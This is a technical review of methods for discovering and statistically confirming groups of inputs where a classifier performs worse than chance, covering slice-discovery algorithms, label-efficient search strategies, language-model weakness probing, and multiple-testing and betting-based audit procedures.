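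Kim and colleagues tried this on a model that classified faces by gender. Its error rate was 1.6% on celebrity photographs like those it had trained on, but 9.9% on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin tone. They ran the audit on 855 labelled faces and tested the result on 415 others. The auditor received only a compressed representation of each image, with no skin tone labels.

| Error rate | Before | After correction | After retraining the last layers |
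|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Women with dark skin | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

Retraining on the same labels worked better here, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service rarely have. The correction needs only the model's output probabilities. The error rate on men rose after the correction, although Kim and colleagues prove a "do no harm" guarantee. That guarantee limits a group's new error rate to three times the old one plus a small term, so a group that was doing well can still get noticeably worse.

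An auditor outputs a score for each input, so someone still has to describe the groups. Kim and colleagues looked at the faces with the largest scores, which were of women in the first round and of women with dark skin in the second. If the data has recorded features, the auditor can instead be a small decision tree, as in their test on income data. With at most five levels, each branch is a readable list of at most five conditions.

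### Newer methods

Domino looks for coherent groups only indirectly, by clustering. Yu and colleagues measure coherence directly. They link each input to its nearest neighbours in embedding space and define a group's manifold compactness as the average number of links from a member to other members. Their method, MCSD, then gives each case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

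where lᵢ is the classifier's loss on case i (a measure of how wrong it is), and qᵢⱼ is 1 if case j is among the nearest neighbours of case i and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards error and the second rewards compactness. A limit on the total weight fixes the group's size, and the cases with the largest weights form the group. To find another group, one removes these cases and repeats the search.

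Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with Domino on 886 settings from Domino's benchmark. MCSD's average precision-at-10 was 47.4% when the errors came from a misleading feature, compared with 36.2% for Domino. The scores were 61.1% and 52.5% for rare inputs, and 60.6% and 51.7% for noisy labels. MCSD also scored higher on compactness, but that is much weaker evidence because MCSD maximises compactness.

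Another weakness of Domino is that its descriptions come from CLIP, which has no information about how the classifier reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) addresses this with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the cases that such a model got wrong and finds the concepts whose values most affect its answers. It then clusters the mistakes by the model's scores for those concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that matter most to membership.

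This can reveal causes of error beyond the obvious one. In the Waterbirds photographs, water birds usually appear on water and land birds on land, so researchers expect models to rely on the background. Konforti and colleagues found that in one cluster of land birds misclassified as water birds, the model had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background alone does not explain the mistakes, since the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed on water.

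On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE had a precision-at-10 of 0.83 with one way of training the concept model and 0.78 with another, while Domino scored 0.62 and 0.72 on the same models. CB-SLICE had the highest average score in seven of eight such comparisons across four datasets. Part of its advantage probably comes from clustering only mistakes, which leaves fewer cases that could distort the clusters. CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model and training data with labelled concepts, so it cannot directly explain an existing classifier of another kind.

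Zhang and colleagues study models that locate objects in photographs, where a mistake may depend on something next to the object. In their method, GH-ESD, a language model suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", some from its general knowledge and others from captions of the data. A second model, for images and text, scores how well each object fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more common as the fit improves. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors followed no consistent trend.

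On a benchmark that took annotators 1,500 hours to label, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. Suggestions from general knowledge alone scored 0.62 and those from the data alone scored 0.21, so most of the useful ideas came from the language model's general knowledge. The benchmark is easier than real use because it replaces the detectors' predictions with correct answers outside the known error groups, which leaves no unrelated errors to mislead a method.

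Scores from different papers are not comparable, even on the same photographs. Domino had a perfect precision-at-10 on Waterbirds in Zhang and colleagues' tests but scored between 0.53 and 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues avoided the official validation set, in which birds appear on unusual backgrounds far more often than in the training data. Someone with an ordinary random sample of labelled cases can expect results closer to the lower figures.

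### How people interpret the groups

Benchmarks score the groups themselves, but a user has to turn those groups into a correct statement about the classifier. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people can do this. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs on which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's mistakes.

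The students proposed 180 hypotheses about where the model did badly. Johnson and colleagues then searched for other photographs that matched each hypothesis and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy on that type of object. They could test only 136 of the hypotheses, because the others had too few matching photographs.

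| Source of the photographs | Photographs that fit the description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Domino's groups clearly led to more correct hypotheses than random mistakes did, while PlaneSpot's lead over random mistakes could be due to chance. Domino's groups also led to far more correct hypotheses than PlaneSpot's, although the two methods' groups were equally easy to describe. Within these groups, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct about as often as descriptions overall (60% against 61%).

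Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for mistakes. If a model misses 10% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind a fence, it will miss about 30 in 300 photographs of a giraffe behind a fence. A method might put 20 of those 30 photographs in a group. That group looks like strong evidence of a problem with fences, because every photograph in it shows a giraffe behind a fence and the model misses every one. But the model does no worse with fences than without them.

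People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. It therefore makes sense to ask several people to describe a group and test each description separately.

### Collecting every case that fits a description

Checking all the cases that fit a description, including those the classifier got right, avoids the fence mistake. Yang and colleagues cite the human evaluation as a reason for SemSlicer, which uses language models to collect these cases. The user supplies a word or phrase, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes/no question about each text. In the most accurate fully automatic version, a strong model answers the question for eight examples, which then guide a smaller, cheaper model in answering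 it for the whole dataset. For 6,000 online comments, this took 13.5 minutes and cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

The collected groups are imperfect but good enough to be useful. Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members they already knew, including comments about particular religions and reviews of particular products. On seven of these groups, a classifier did significantly worse than its average for the dataset. Using the groups SemSlicer collected, they found all seven, with one false alarm, where the classifier's accuracy was 63.8% on the collected cases and 70.6% on the true group.

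Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes were errors in the human annotations. Yang and colleagues read 40 comments that SemSlicer had included in a group but the annotators had not, and judged that 24 of them belonged there. These comments often referred to the group's topic indirectly, for example by mentioning scripture but not Christianity.

### Keeping only the groups below chance

These methods all look for groups on which a classifier does worse than its average, but it still does better than chance on most of the groups they find. In Yang and colleagues' test of seven weak groups, the classifier's accuracy was 47.3% on comments about disabled people and between 53% and 87% on the other six groups. The group below 50% has about 485 comments, so the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points and the true accuracy could easily be above 50%. GH-ESD's trend test has the same limitation,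 since a condition can pass if the error rate rises from 5% to 20%.

A few extra steps turn a list of weak groups into a list of candidate failure regions:

1. Remove the correct answer from the description. The classifier's own prediction can stay, because it is known for every new case.
2. Collect all the labelled cases that fit the description, whether the classifier was right or wrong, preferably from labels that the search did not use.
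3. Keep the group only if accuracy is below the chance level, 1/k.

The first step eliminates many impressive results. Yu and colleagues ran MCSD on a model that decides whether people in photographs have blond hair. Among blond people, MCSD found a group, apparently all men, on which the model's accuracy was 33.8%. But the description "men with blond hair" contains the correct answer. Without the answer, the description is just "men", which also covers all the dark-haired men. The model was right on 98.2% of people without blond hair. Konforti and colleagues' clusters require the same care because they contain only mistakes, so the classifier's accuracy on them is always zero.

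*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) presents Edisa, a method for text that already does much of this. Edisa fits a statistical model, similar to Domino's, to labelled data and marks the groups on which the classifier's accuracy is below a threshold the user chooses. Setting the threshold to 1/k limits the marked groups to those that are below chance in the labelled data. Edisa then assigns unlabelled cases to groups.

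Hua and colleagues tested Edisa on nine tasks with three older language models. On average, BERT was wrong on 63% of the cases that Edisa flagged, RoBERTa on 57% and ELECTRA on 51%. When a task has two possible answers, reversing predictions that are wrong more than half the time would remove more errors than it adds. Among comments that mention religion, for example, BERT was wrong on 87% of the 135 flagged cases, so reversing all of them would remove 118 errors and add 17. When a task has more than two answers, a model can be wrong more than half the time and still do better than chance. On MNLI, which has three, BERT was wrong on 61% of the flagged cases, but its 39% accuracy was above the 33% expected by chance.

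The benefit does not hold for every model. On the same comments about religion, RoBERTa was wrong on only 44% of the flagged cases, so reversing those predictions would have made it less accurate. Edisa also became less accurate when it had fewer labelled cases to learn from. Hua and colleagues recommend a labelled set at least twice the size of the unlabelled one, which is impractical with a small labelling budget.

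Some regions are too small to find in existing labels. If a region contains 0.5% of all cases, a random sample of 400 labelled cases will include about two of them, too few for any search to be much use. The alternative is to collect new labels where they are most useful. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by asking people to confirm whether selected cases belong to a suspected group.

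## Choosing which inputs people should label to find unknown regions

If too few of the labeled cases come from a region to reveal it, someone has to choose new cases to label. The simplest way is to choose at random, so a more elaborate method is worth using only if it needs fewer labels to find such regions.

### What random labels find

In the running example, the failure region contains 5% of cases and the classifier gets 80% of those wrong, so a randomly chosen case has a 4% chance of being an error from that region. The probability that n random labels include at least one such error is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 74 labels. If the region contained 0.1% of cases and had the same error rate, reaching 95% would take about 3,700 labels. The number of labels needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the product of the region's share of cases and its error rate.

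One error is not enough to identify a region. Labeling a hundred random inputs yields about four errors inside the region and five outside it, with no indication of which are which. Someone reading all nine might notice what the four have in common, or only a coincidental similarity among the other five.

Testing a guess takes far fewer labels than arriving at one. If the reader guesses the right description, ten labels on cases that fit it will turn up about eight errors, while ten labels on ordinary cases will usually turn up one or none. Finding each error from the region takes about 25 labels before the region is known, and 1.25 afterwards. Most search methods try to reduce the first number.

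### How software failures cluster

Software testers have the same problem, since a faulty program may fail on only a few of its possible inputs. They distinguish three patterns of failure, which Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, illustrate with short programs that take two numbers, X and Y:

- **Block:** The failing inputs fill a compact area. One program should double X when both numbers are between 0 and 10, but returns X unchanged, so it fails throughout that square.
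- **Strip:** The failing inputs form a narrow band. Another program checks whether Y is at most 0 when it should check whether Y is at most 1, so it fails only between the two boundaries.
- **Point:** The failing inputs are scattered. A third program subtracts when it should add, but only if both numbers are multiples of 4.

Earlier studies suggest that failing inputs form blocks and strips more often than isolated points. If so, an input close to one that passed will probably pass too, and a distant input is a better test. Adaptive random testing uses this idea. In its basic form, a program draws several random candidates and tests the one whose nearest already-tested input is farthest away.

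Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which this method needed up to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure in 12 numerical programs with planted errors. Little further improvement is possible. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that even a tester who knows a failure region's size, shape and orientation needs, on average, at least half as many tests as random testing.

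Suppose a program's inputs divide into 20 equal cells and the program fails on every input in one of them. Random testing takes 20 tests on average to hit that cell. Testing each cell once, in any order, takes 10.5 on average. Spreading the tests out avoids repetition but doesn't show which cell to test first.

### When this carries over to classifiers

Adaptive random testing works best when inputs have few dimensions and failures are rare and lie in a few compact regions, according to the survey by Huang and colleagues. But inputs to text and image classifiers often have hundreds of dimensions, even after an embedding has compressed them.

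It also needs a distance that reflects how the program treats its inputs. The survey's example is a program that checks dates. "2019-01-31" and "2019-01-3X" differ by one character, but only the first is valid, while "1998-12-24" looks quite different and is also valid. Similarly, in the sentence pairs that BERT got wrong, swapping the subject and object changes the right answer but not the words, so a distance based on shared words would place those pairs very close to pairs it gets right.

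Unlike a conventional program, a classifier can give right answers inside a failure region. In the running example, a fifth of the answers there are right. Adaptive random testing would treat each of these as a pass and avoid nearby inputs, most of which the classifier gets wrong. It would also stop at the first failure, which is more likely to come from outside the region than inside it.

The survey recommends the method when calculating distances takes much less time than running a test, which is nearly always true when a test means asking a person for a label. Yoon and Feldt (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, applied it to prompt templates, the reusable instructions that software sends to a language model. Their version, which used distances between strings of text and took into account whether earlier tests had passed or failed, found failures with fewer tests.

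Once a tester has one failing input, a different method can trace the region around it. Huang, Sun and colleagues step away from the input in a fixed direction until the program stops failing, then turn back and halve the step, repeating this to close in on the boundary. They assume numerical inputs and a single convex region. With a classifier, each step would need a human label, and if the classifier happened to be right about an input inside the region, the tester could mistake that input for the boundary.

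### Grouping cases and following the errors

If we divide the cases into groups before labelling, a few labels can represent a whole group. Suppose the 10,000 cases in the running example form 20 groups of 500, one of which is exactly the failure region. Labelling three cases from each group takes 60 labels. There is a 90% chance that at least two of the three labelled cases from the failure region are errors, and only a 13% chance that this happens in at least one of the other 19 groups.

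The result depends heavily on the grouping. If the region were spread evenly over four groups, each would have an error rate of about 24%, and three labeled inputs from a group would include at least two errors only 14% of the time. If it were spread evenly over all 20, every group would have an error rate of 8.75%, and grouping would not help.

Lakkaraju and colleagues combine grouping inputs with a bandit, an algorithm that balances trying new options against repeating good ones. They look for "unknown unknowns", errors that a classifier makes with high confidence, and search only the cases it assigned to one important class with confidence above 65%.

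Their first step is to find groups of inputs with short descriptions, such as combinations of feature values. It favours groups whose members have similar features and classifier confidence, and differ from the members of other groups. Confidence matters because the classifier probably reached its answers in the same way for two similar inputs with similar confidence, so if one answer is wrong, the other may be too.

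The second step treats each group as an arm of the bandit, by analogy with a row of slot machines. After one label from each group, the next label goes to the group with the highest score:

average reward + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of labels already spent on the group and N is the total. The reward is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, less a small charge for the effort of labelling. The second term is larger for groups with few labels.

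Suppose people have found eight errors in ten labeled inputs from one group and none in two from another. Ignoring the penalty for effort, the groups score 1.50 and 1.58, so the second group gets the next label. If the classifier is right on that input too, the second group's score drops to 1.31 and the search returns to the first. Lakkaraju and colleagues also give older results less weight as a group shrinks, because each error found leaves one fewer to find.

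They tested the method on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. For the Amazon reviews, they trained the classifier on electronics and tested it on books. For the other three datasets, they removed certain kinds of example from the training data. Errors were more concentrated in their groups than in random groups of the same sizes. Entropy, which measures how evenly the errors are spread, was 32% to 37% lower.

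The full method earned more reward than choosing cases at random, by least similarity to the training data, or by lowest confidence. On the photographs, it labelled all the white chihuahuas and many brown dogs, both of which were missing from the training data. It labelled few white cats, which the training data included.

These tests allowed a generous number of labels, 20% of the cases searched. In the running example, that would be 2,000 labels, and labeling 2,000 random cases would already find about 80 errors from the failure region. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what the method can do with a hundred labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues also acknowledge that no method can beat blind search if the available features cannot distinguish the errors from other cases.

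### Errors that the confidence already predicted

A classifier that is 70% confident should be wrong 30% of the time. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) argue that a search which finds errors at this rate has only confirmed the error rate implied by the classifier's confidence. They propose the standardized discovery ratio, which divides the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidence of the labelled cases. If ten cases each have 90% confidence, we expect one error, so finding eight gives a ratio of 8.

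The objection is sound. The ratio is also relevant to failure regions, where its expected value is always above 1. When a classifier chooses between two answers and gives the one to which it assigns the higher probability, its confidence is at least 50%, so its expected error rate is at most 50%. Its actual error rate in a failure region is above 50%.

However, a group can have a high ratio without being a failure region. A group with 99% confidence and 5% error has a ratio of 5, although voting would work well on it, while a group with 60% confidence and 80% error has a ratio of only 2. Someone looking for regions below chance can use the ratio to check whether a search is finding more errors than the classifier's confidence implies, and the error rate to choose which groups to pursue.

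Maurer and Bennette's search is based on the problem of where to build warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Each error found adds ln(1 / (1 − c)) to the search's score, where c is the classifier's confidence. That is 1.05 at 65% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. The search then subtracts the average distance between a case and the nearest error found, so the score favors errors that are spread out. After each label, a logistic regression re-estimates every case's chance of being an error, and the search picks the case with the highest expected gain to label next.

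They ran this search 1,000 times on each of four datasets, with 100 labels for every 1,000 cases. The datasets came from the same sources as Lakkaraju and colleagues' data. On two of them, the classifier was most overconfident just above the 65% threshold, and every method did about equally well. On the Amazon reviews and the photographs, where the classifier was overconfident at higher levels, the new search usually had the highest ratio. Its median ratio on the photographs was 1.2 times that of a search designed to cover the whole dataset, and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and a search that took the least confident cases. With a smaller budget and this measure of success, the bandit had no advantage over taking the least confident cases.

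Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, choose which images to label by measuring how much an image's pixels must change before the classifier changes its answer. They compare this amount with the usual amount for images the classifier labels with similar confidence. People first label the images whose answers change unusually easily, because those answers may rest on a fragile feature. The measurement needs no human labels, but it requires many calls to the classifier for each image.

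In tests with 50 labels on three image datasets, this search had the highest average ratio of the methods compared. For a cat-and-dog classifier trained without black cats, the ratio was about 4 after 20 labels and still above 2 after 50, while the other methods stayed close to 1. Bennette and colleagues had adjusted the classifiers' confidence to match their accuracy on validation data, so poor calibration does not easily explain these results. Many of the errors were on images of dogs with light fur or light backgrounds, which suggests a region that a person could describe.

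The falling ratio suggests using this search for the first few labels and then switching to a method that learns from them. The search also depends on wrong answers being easy to change by altering the image slightly. If a misleading feature is so strong that the wrong answer doesn't change even after large alterations, the search will rank that image near the bottom.

### Directing labels to where a classifier is weak

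*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) studies how to train a better classifier when many of the people supplying labels are unreliable. Its algorithm alternates between labelling and training, so that it can concentrate on the inputs that the current classifier gets wrong. The usual approach is to collect several opinions on every example and then train on the majority answers.

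One method first trains a rough classifier on a small set of carefully labelled examples. It then filters a larger set by asking people, one at a time, about each input. It drops an input as soon as a majority of the answers so far agrees with the classifier. If that doesn't happen within a fixed number of questions, it keeps the input as a probable error.

If 70% of the labellers are always right, the algorithm needs at most 2.5 answers on average to drop an input that the classifier gets right. An input that the classifier gets wrong is kept with probability at least 4/7. The algorithm collects more opinions on the inputs it keeps and trains a second classifier on a mixture of inputs in which the first classifier is wrong half the time. It then trains a third on inputs where the first two disagree, and returns the majority answer of the three.

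If each classifier has error p on the inputs chosen for it, the final error is at most 3p² − 2p³. The formula is the same as for three independent voters, but the classifiers don't need to be independent, because the second and third are trained on inputs that are hard for the earlier ones. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the average number of answers per training example stays constant as the training set grows. This average rises with simple majority labelling.

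The theorem assumes that some classifier of the chosen type is right on every input and that the learner can find it. It also requires clearly more than half of the labellers to be perfect, although the others may answer in any way. When only 40% are perfect, one question answered by an expert is enough to screen out the unsuitable labellers.

The filter's main limitation on a small budget is that it needs at least one person's answer for every input. Filtering 1,000 random cases from the running example could take about 2,300 answers on the cases the classifier gets right. The filter avoids collecting repeated opinions on easy cases, but it doesn't make a small region more likely to appear in the sample.

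*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* asks people whether online comments belong to a particular group, instead of asking for the correct answers. It uses their responses to train a second classifier, which recognises each group from Llama 3.1-8B's internal representations. Asking about the comments this classifier was least certain about worked better than asking about random or deliberately varied ones. A few hundred answers were enough for it to recognise comments about women or Christians. Groups defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness or disagreement, were harder to recognise, and for some of them the classifier barely improved with fewer than 1,000 answers.

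The best result for the disagreement group was 85.8% accuracy with 250 answers, 2% of those available, but it required careful tuning. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when a group is small. If a group contains 5% of the comments, a rule that places no comments in the group is 95% accurate.

### Searching for language-model weaknesses on a budget

Recent methods generate new test questions instead of choosing from existing cases. They usually avoid human labels by using only questions whose answers a program can check, so the budget limits the number of model calls.

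*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for facts that a model gets wrong. A language model writes multiple-choice questions about 40 random paragraphs. If the tested model misses more than half the questions about a paragraph, the search looks for similar paragraphs and tests the model on some of them. It abandons a line of search when the model makes too few errors on the paragraphs found that way.

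Eight models got an average of 38% of this method's questions wrong, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier method given the same number of questions. The cost per error was a ninth of AutoBencher's. Song and colleagues also report 40.7 times as many errors as another method, Automated Capability Discovery, but that is a ratio of failed paragraphs to failed tasks. Five students checked 1,000 of the generated questions and found that the source paragraph supported every answer. An error rate of 38% is better than chance on any multiple-choice test, so most of these weaknesses are probably not failure regions.

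A method that only follows past errors may never leave the first weak area it finds. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the budget between two kinds of search. One gives a question-writing model examples of its earlier questions and asks it for a new topic, much as adaptive random testing moves away from earlier tests. The other makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name, to see whether the error recurs. *ProbeLLM* uses a score like the bandit's to choose which to do next. No fixed split between the two was consistently best.

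On Llama 3.1-8B, 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions produced errors, depending on the benchmark that supplied the starting questions. The figures for two earlier methods were 38% to 67% and 35% to 46%. The search made the questions difficult on purpose, so these rates do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use. Each question cost less than $0.10. ProbeLLM then groups the errors and uses a language model to describe each group, giving it similar questions that the tested model got right. This contrast makes it less likely that the description will attribute the errors to a harmless feature, like the fence in front of the giraffe.

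The cost of finding a weakness also depends on how common weaknesses are. *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* (2025) searches for questions that expose a model's weaknesses in languages other than English. Finding one cost less than $0.05 in most languages but more in French and Spanish, which are closer to English. *CART* (2026) adapts its attacks on a model to the weaknesses it has already observed, and it used a fixed budget more productively than replaying a fixed set of tests did. It also warns that too many categories leave too few tests in each for a reliable estimate. For example, 100 labels split evenly across 50 categories leave only two per category.

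### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing about where errors lie | About 3 / (mass × local error rate) labels for a 95% chance of one error | Small regions |
| Adaptive random testing | Errors cluster under the chosen distance | At best, half as many tests as random sampling | Scattered regions, and those the distance does not separate |
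| Groups and a bandit | The available features separate errors from other cases | At least one label per group | Regions spread over many groups, and errors with low confidence |
| Facility locations | Features and confidence predict errors | 100 labels in the published tests | Regions that a logistic regression cannot fit |
| Adversarial distances | Wrong answers are unusually easy to flip | 50 labels in the published tests, and many classifier calls | Wrong answers that survive large changes |
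| Crowd filtering | Enough labellers are perfect, and a perfect classifier is learnable | At least one label for every input filtered | Regions too small to appear in the sample |
| Generated questions | A program can write questions and check the answers | Often under $0.10 per question, with few or no human labels | Errors that only a person can judge, and topics the generator does not try |

If a program can check the answers, generating questions is the easiest way to get ideas about where a classifier fails. If only people can judge them, the choice depends mainly on how small a region is worth finding. In the running example, labeling 200 random inputs would reveal about eight errors inside the region and ten outside it, which may be enough for a careful reader to guess how to describe the region.

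A region with 0.1% of the 10,000 cases contains only ten of them, and labeling 200 cases at random will probably miss all ten. Grouping the cases does not solve this by itself, because groups of ten would leave 1,000 groups to sample. To find such a region with few labels, people need a reason to look in some groups first, such as a second model's disagreement with the classifier or an expert's suspicion.

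## Confirming that a suspected region is worse than chance

The labels that suggested a failure region cannot be used to confirm it, because some of the groups a search finds have many errors only by luck. Suppose a search covers 100 separate groups with 20 labelled cases in each, and the classifier's true accuracy is exactly 50% in every group. There is a 45% chance that the classifier will get 4 or fewer cases right in at least one group. That group would appear to have an error rate of at least 80%, but the classifier would get about half of new cases from it right.

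In the extreme case, one can draw a region around the classifier's errors themselves, which *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) calls overfitting a fairness constraint. Confirming that a region is worse than chance therefore requires new labels.

### One region and twenty new labels

To test a single candidate, fix its description, draw random cases that fit it and that the search did not use, have people label them, and count the right answers. With two possible answers, the hypothesis to reject is that accuracy in the region is at least 50%. The p-value is the probability of so few right answers if accuracy were exactly 50%, which is the hardest case to rule out. For 4 right answers out of 20, it is

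(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ = 0.006,

well below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Five right answers would also pass (0.021), but six would not (0.058).

The labeled cases have to be a random sample of the region. If people label only the cases on which the classifier is least confident, the result applies to those cases, not the whole region.

A test's power is the probability that it confirms a region that really is worse than chance. If the true accuracy is 20%, as in the running example, 20 labels give a power of 80%. Regions closer to chance need many more labels, about 600 for the same power if the true accuracy is 45%. A large enough vote would nevertheless get both regions wrong.

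With k possible answers, 1/k replaces 50% as the chance level, and the test is harder to pass. With four answers, a region passes only if the classifier gets at most 1 of the 20 cases right. Even a region where the classifier is 10% accurate would pass only 39% of the time.

### Testing many candidates

New labels do not solve the problem of luck if someone tests 100 candidates on them. If the classifier were exactly 50% accurate on every candidate, there would again be a 45% chance that it got 4 or fewer answers right on at least one of them.

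The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 100 candidates, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. Three right answers out of 20 have a p-value of 0.0013 and two have 0.0002, so a candidate now passes only with 2 right answers or fewer. A region with 20% accuracy will do that badly only 21% of the time. More labels raise the power:

| New labels in the region | Most right answers allowed | Chance of confirming a region with 20% accuracy | Total labels when sampling from all cases |
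|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 21% | 400 |
| 30 | 5 | 43% | 600 |
| 40 | 9 | 73% | 800 |
| 50 | 13 | 89% | 1,000 |

Giving 50 labels to each of 100 candidates would take 5,000 labels. Choosing a shortlist with the old labels takes far fewer new ones, because the correction only has to count the candidates tested on new labels. With five candidates, the cut-off is 0.01, so 4 right answers out of 20 is again low enough to pass. The power is 63%, and the whole test takes 100 labels. However, the shortlist may miss the real region.

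Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. Someone who can tolerate a few can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the confirmed candidates. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position in the list times 0.0005 (a 5% limit divided by 100 candidates). The candidate with that p-value and all those before it pass. For example, if 12 candidates each have 4 right answers out of 20 and the other 88 have more, all 12 pass, because 12 × 0.0005 = 0.006, which is just above their p-value of 0.0059. If only 11 candidates score that low, none of them passes.

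*Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which studies how to report failures found by a search, notes that this guarantee holds only under certain conditions on how the tests depend on one another. Candidate regions often overlap and share labels, so these conditions need checking. The paper also describes a method by Cherian and Candès that repeatedly resamples the data to give guarantees for many groups at once. The paper's own method, JANUS, compares real candidates with artificial decoys but has no formal guarantee.

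Another option, alpha-investing, suits candidate regions that arrive one at a time. Each test uses up part of an error allowance, and each success adds to it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulated sequences of 24 tests for certifying AI systems as acceptable. Alpha-investing certified 92% of the acceptable systems, while a simpler rule that halved the error allowance after each test certified 21%. In the harder of two scenarios, at least one false certification occurred in 34% of the sequences under alpha-investing and 1% under the halving rule, but only about 3% of alpha-investing's certifications were false. When confirming failure regions, a false alarm usually just wastes some labels, so alpha-investing seems the better choice.

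Some search methods don't make such a correction. GH-ESD, by Zhang and colleagues, looks for conditions under which errors become more common. One version keeps a condition if its rank correlation with error is at least 0.5 and its p-value is below 0.05. Among 100 conditions unrelated to error, about five would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, though the correlation threshold would eliminate some of them.

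### The cost of rare regions

If a program can apply the region's description to unlabelled cases, people need to label only cases inside the region. Sometimes a program can't do this, for example because only a person who has studied a case can tell whether it belongs. People then have to label random cases until enough of them fall in the region. Getting n labels inside a region of mass m takes about n/m labels in all, so getting 20 labels in the running example's region takes about 20 / 0.05 = 400.

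That is an average, and being 95% sure of getting at least 20 cases from the region takes about 550 labels. For a region with 0.1% of the cases, even the average is 20,000 labels, twice the number of cases in the example.

Showing that a group is safe takes more labels than showing that it is bad. deVadoss describes a hypothetical system whose maximum acceptable failure rate is 5%. The system fails on 15% of cases in a small group and 2% elsewhere. If the group makes up 1% of all cases, a random audit of 400 cases will approve the system as a whole 85% of the time. To have an 80% chance of certifying a group with an acceptable failure rate of 2%, an auditor needs 312 labels from inside the group. With proportional sampling, that means 31,200 labels in total.

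deVadoss concludes that an overall audit of ordinary size provides no evidence about a small group. That is nearly right for certification. If 40 of the 400 cases come from a group and none of them is a failure, the group's failure rate could still be as high as 8.8%. But the conclusion is too strong when the group is very bad. A random audit of 400 cases in the running example would include about 20 from the failure region, and 16 errors among them would be good evidence against it, provided that someone had described the region beforehand.

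### Audits that change course

The tests so far require the number of labels to be fixed in advance. In practice, people often look at the results as they arrive, switch to a different suspected region, and stop when they feel sure. Ordinary tests are not valid when used this way. Even if the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the p-value will eventually fall below 0.05 if someone recalculates it after every label.

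*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that remains valid when the auditor chooses each case based on all earlier results and can stop at any time. The paper defines a failure mode as a group of inputs with probability mass at least ε and accuracy below a threshold q. If q is the chance level, a failure mode is a region of at least that size where the classifier does worse than chance.

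The audit tests two opposed hypotheses. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, meaning that every group with mass at least ε has accuracy of at least q. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will find one, meaning that after at most m labels it will choose only groups with accuracy below q. Rejecting the model's null shows that a failure mode exists, while rejecting the auditor's null means that the model passes the audit.

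### Testing by betting

The auditor starts with an evidence value of 1 and, before each label, bets that the classifier's accuracy on the chosen group is q − δ instead of q. After seeing the label, the auditor multiplies the evidence by the probability of the result at accuracy q − δ, divided by its probability at accuracy q. With q = 0.5 and a separation δ of 0.2, the bet is on 30% accuracy. An error then multiplies the evidence by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

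If accuracy is exactly 50%, the average multiplier is 1, so the evidence does not grow on average, and at higher accuracy it shrinks on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the evidence ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however the auditor chooses cases and whenever the auditor stops. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Eight errors in a row bring the evidence to only 14.8, but nine bring it to 20.7, which is enough.

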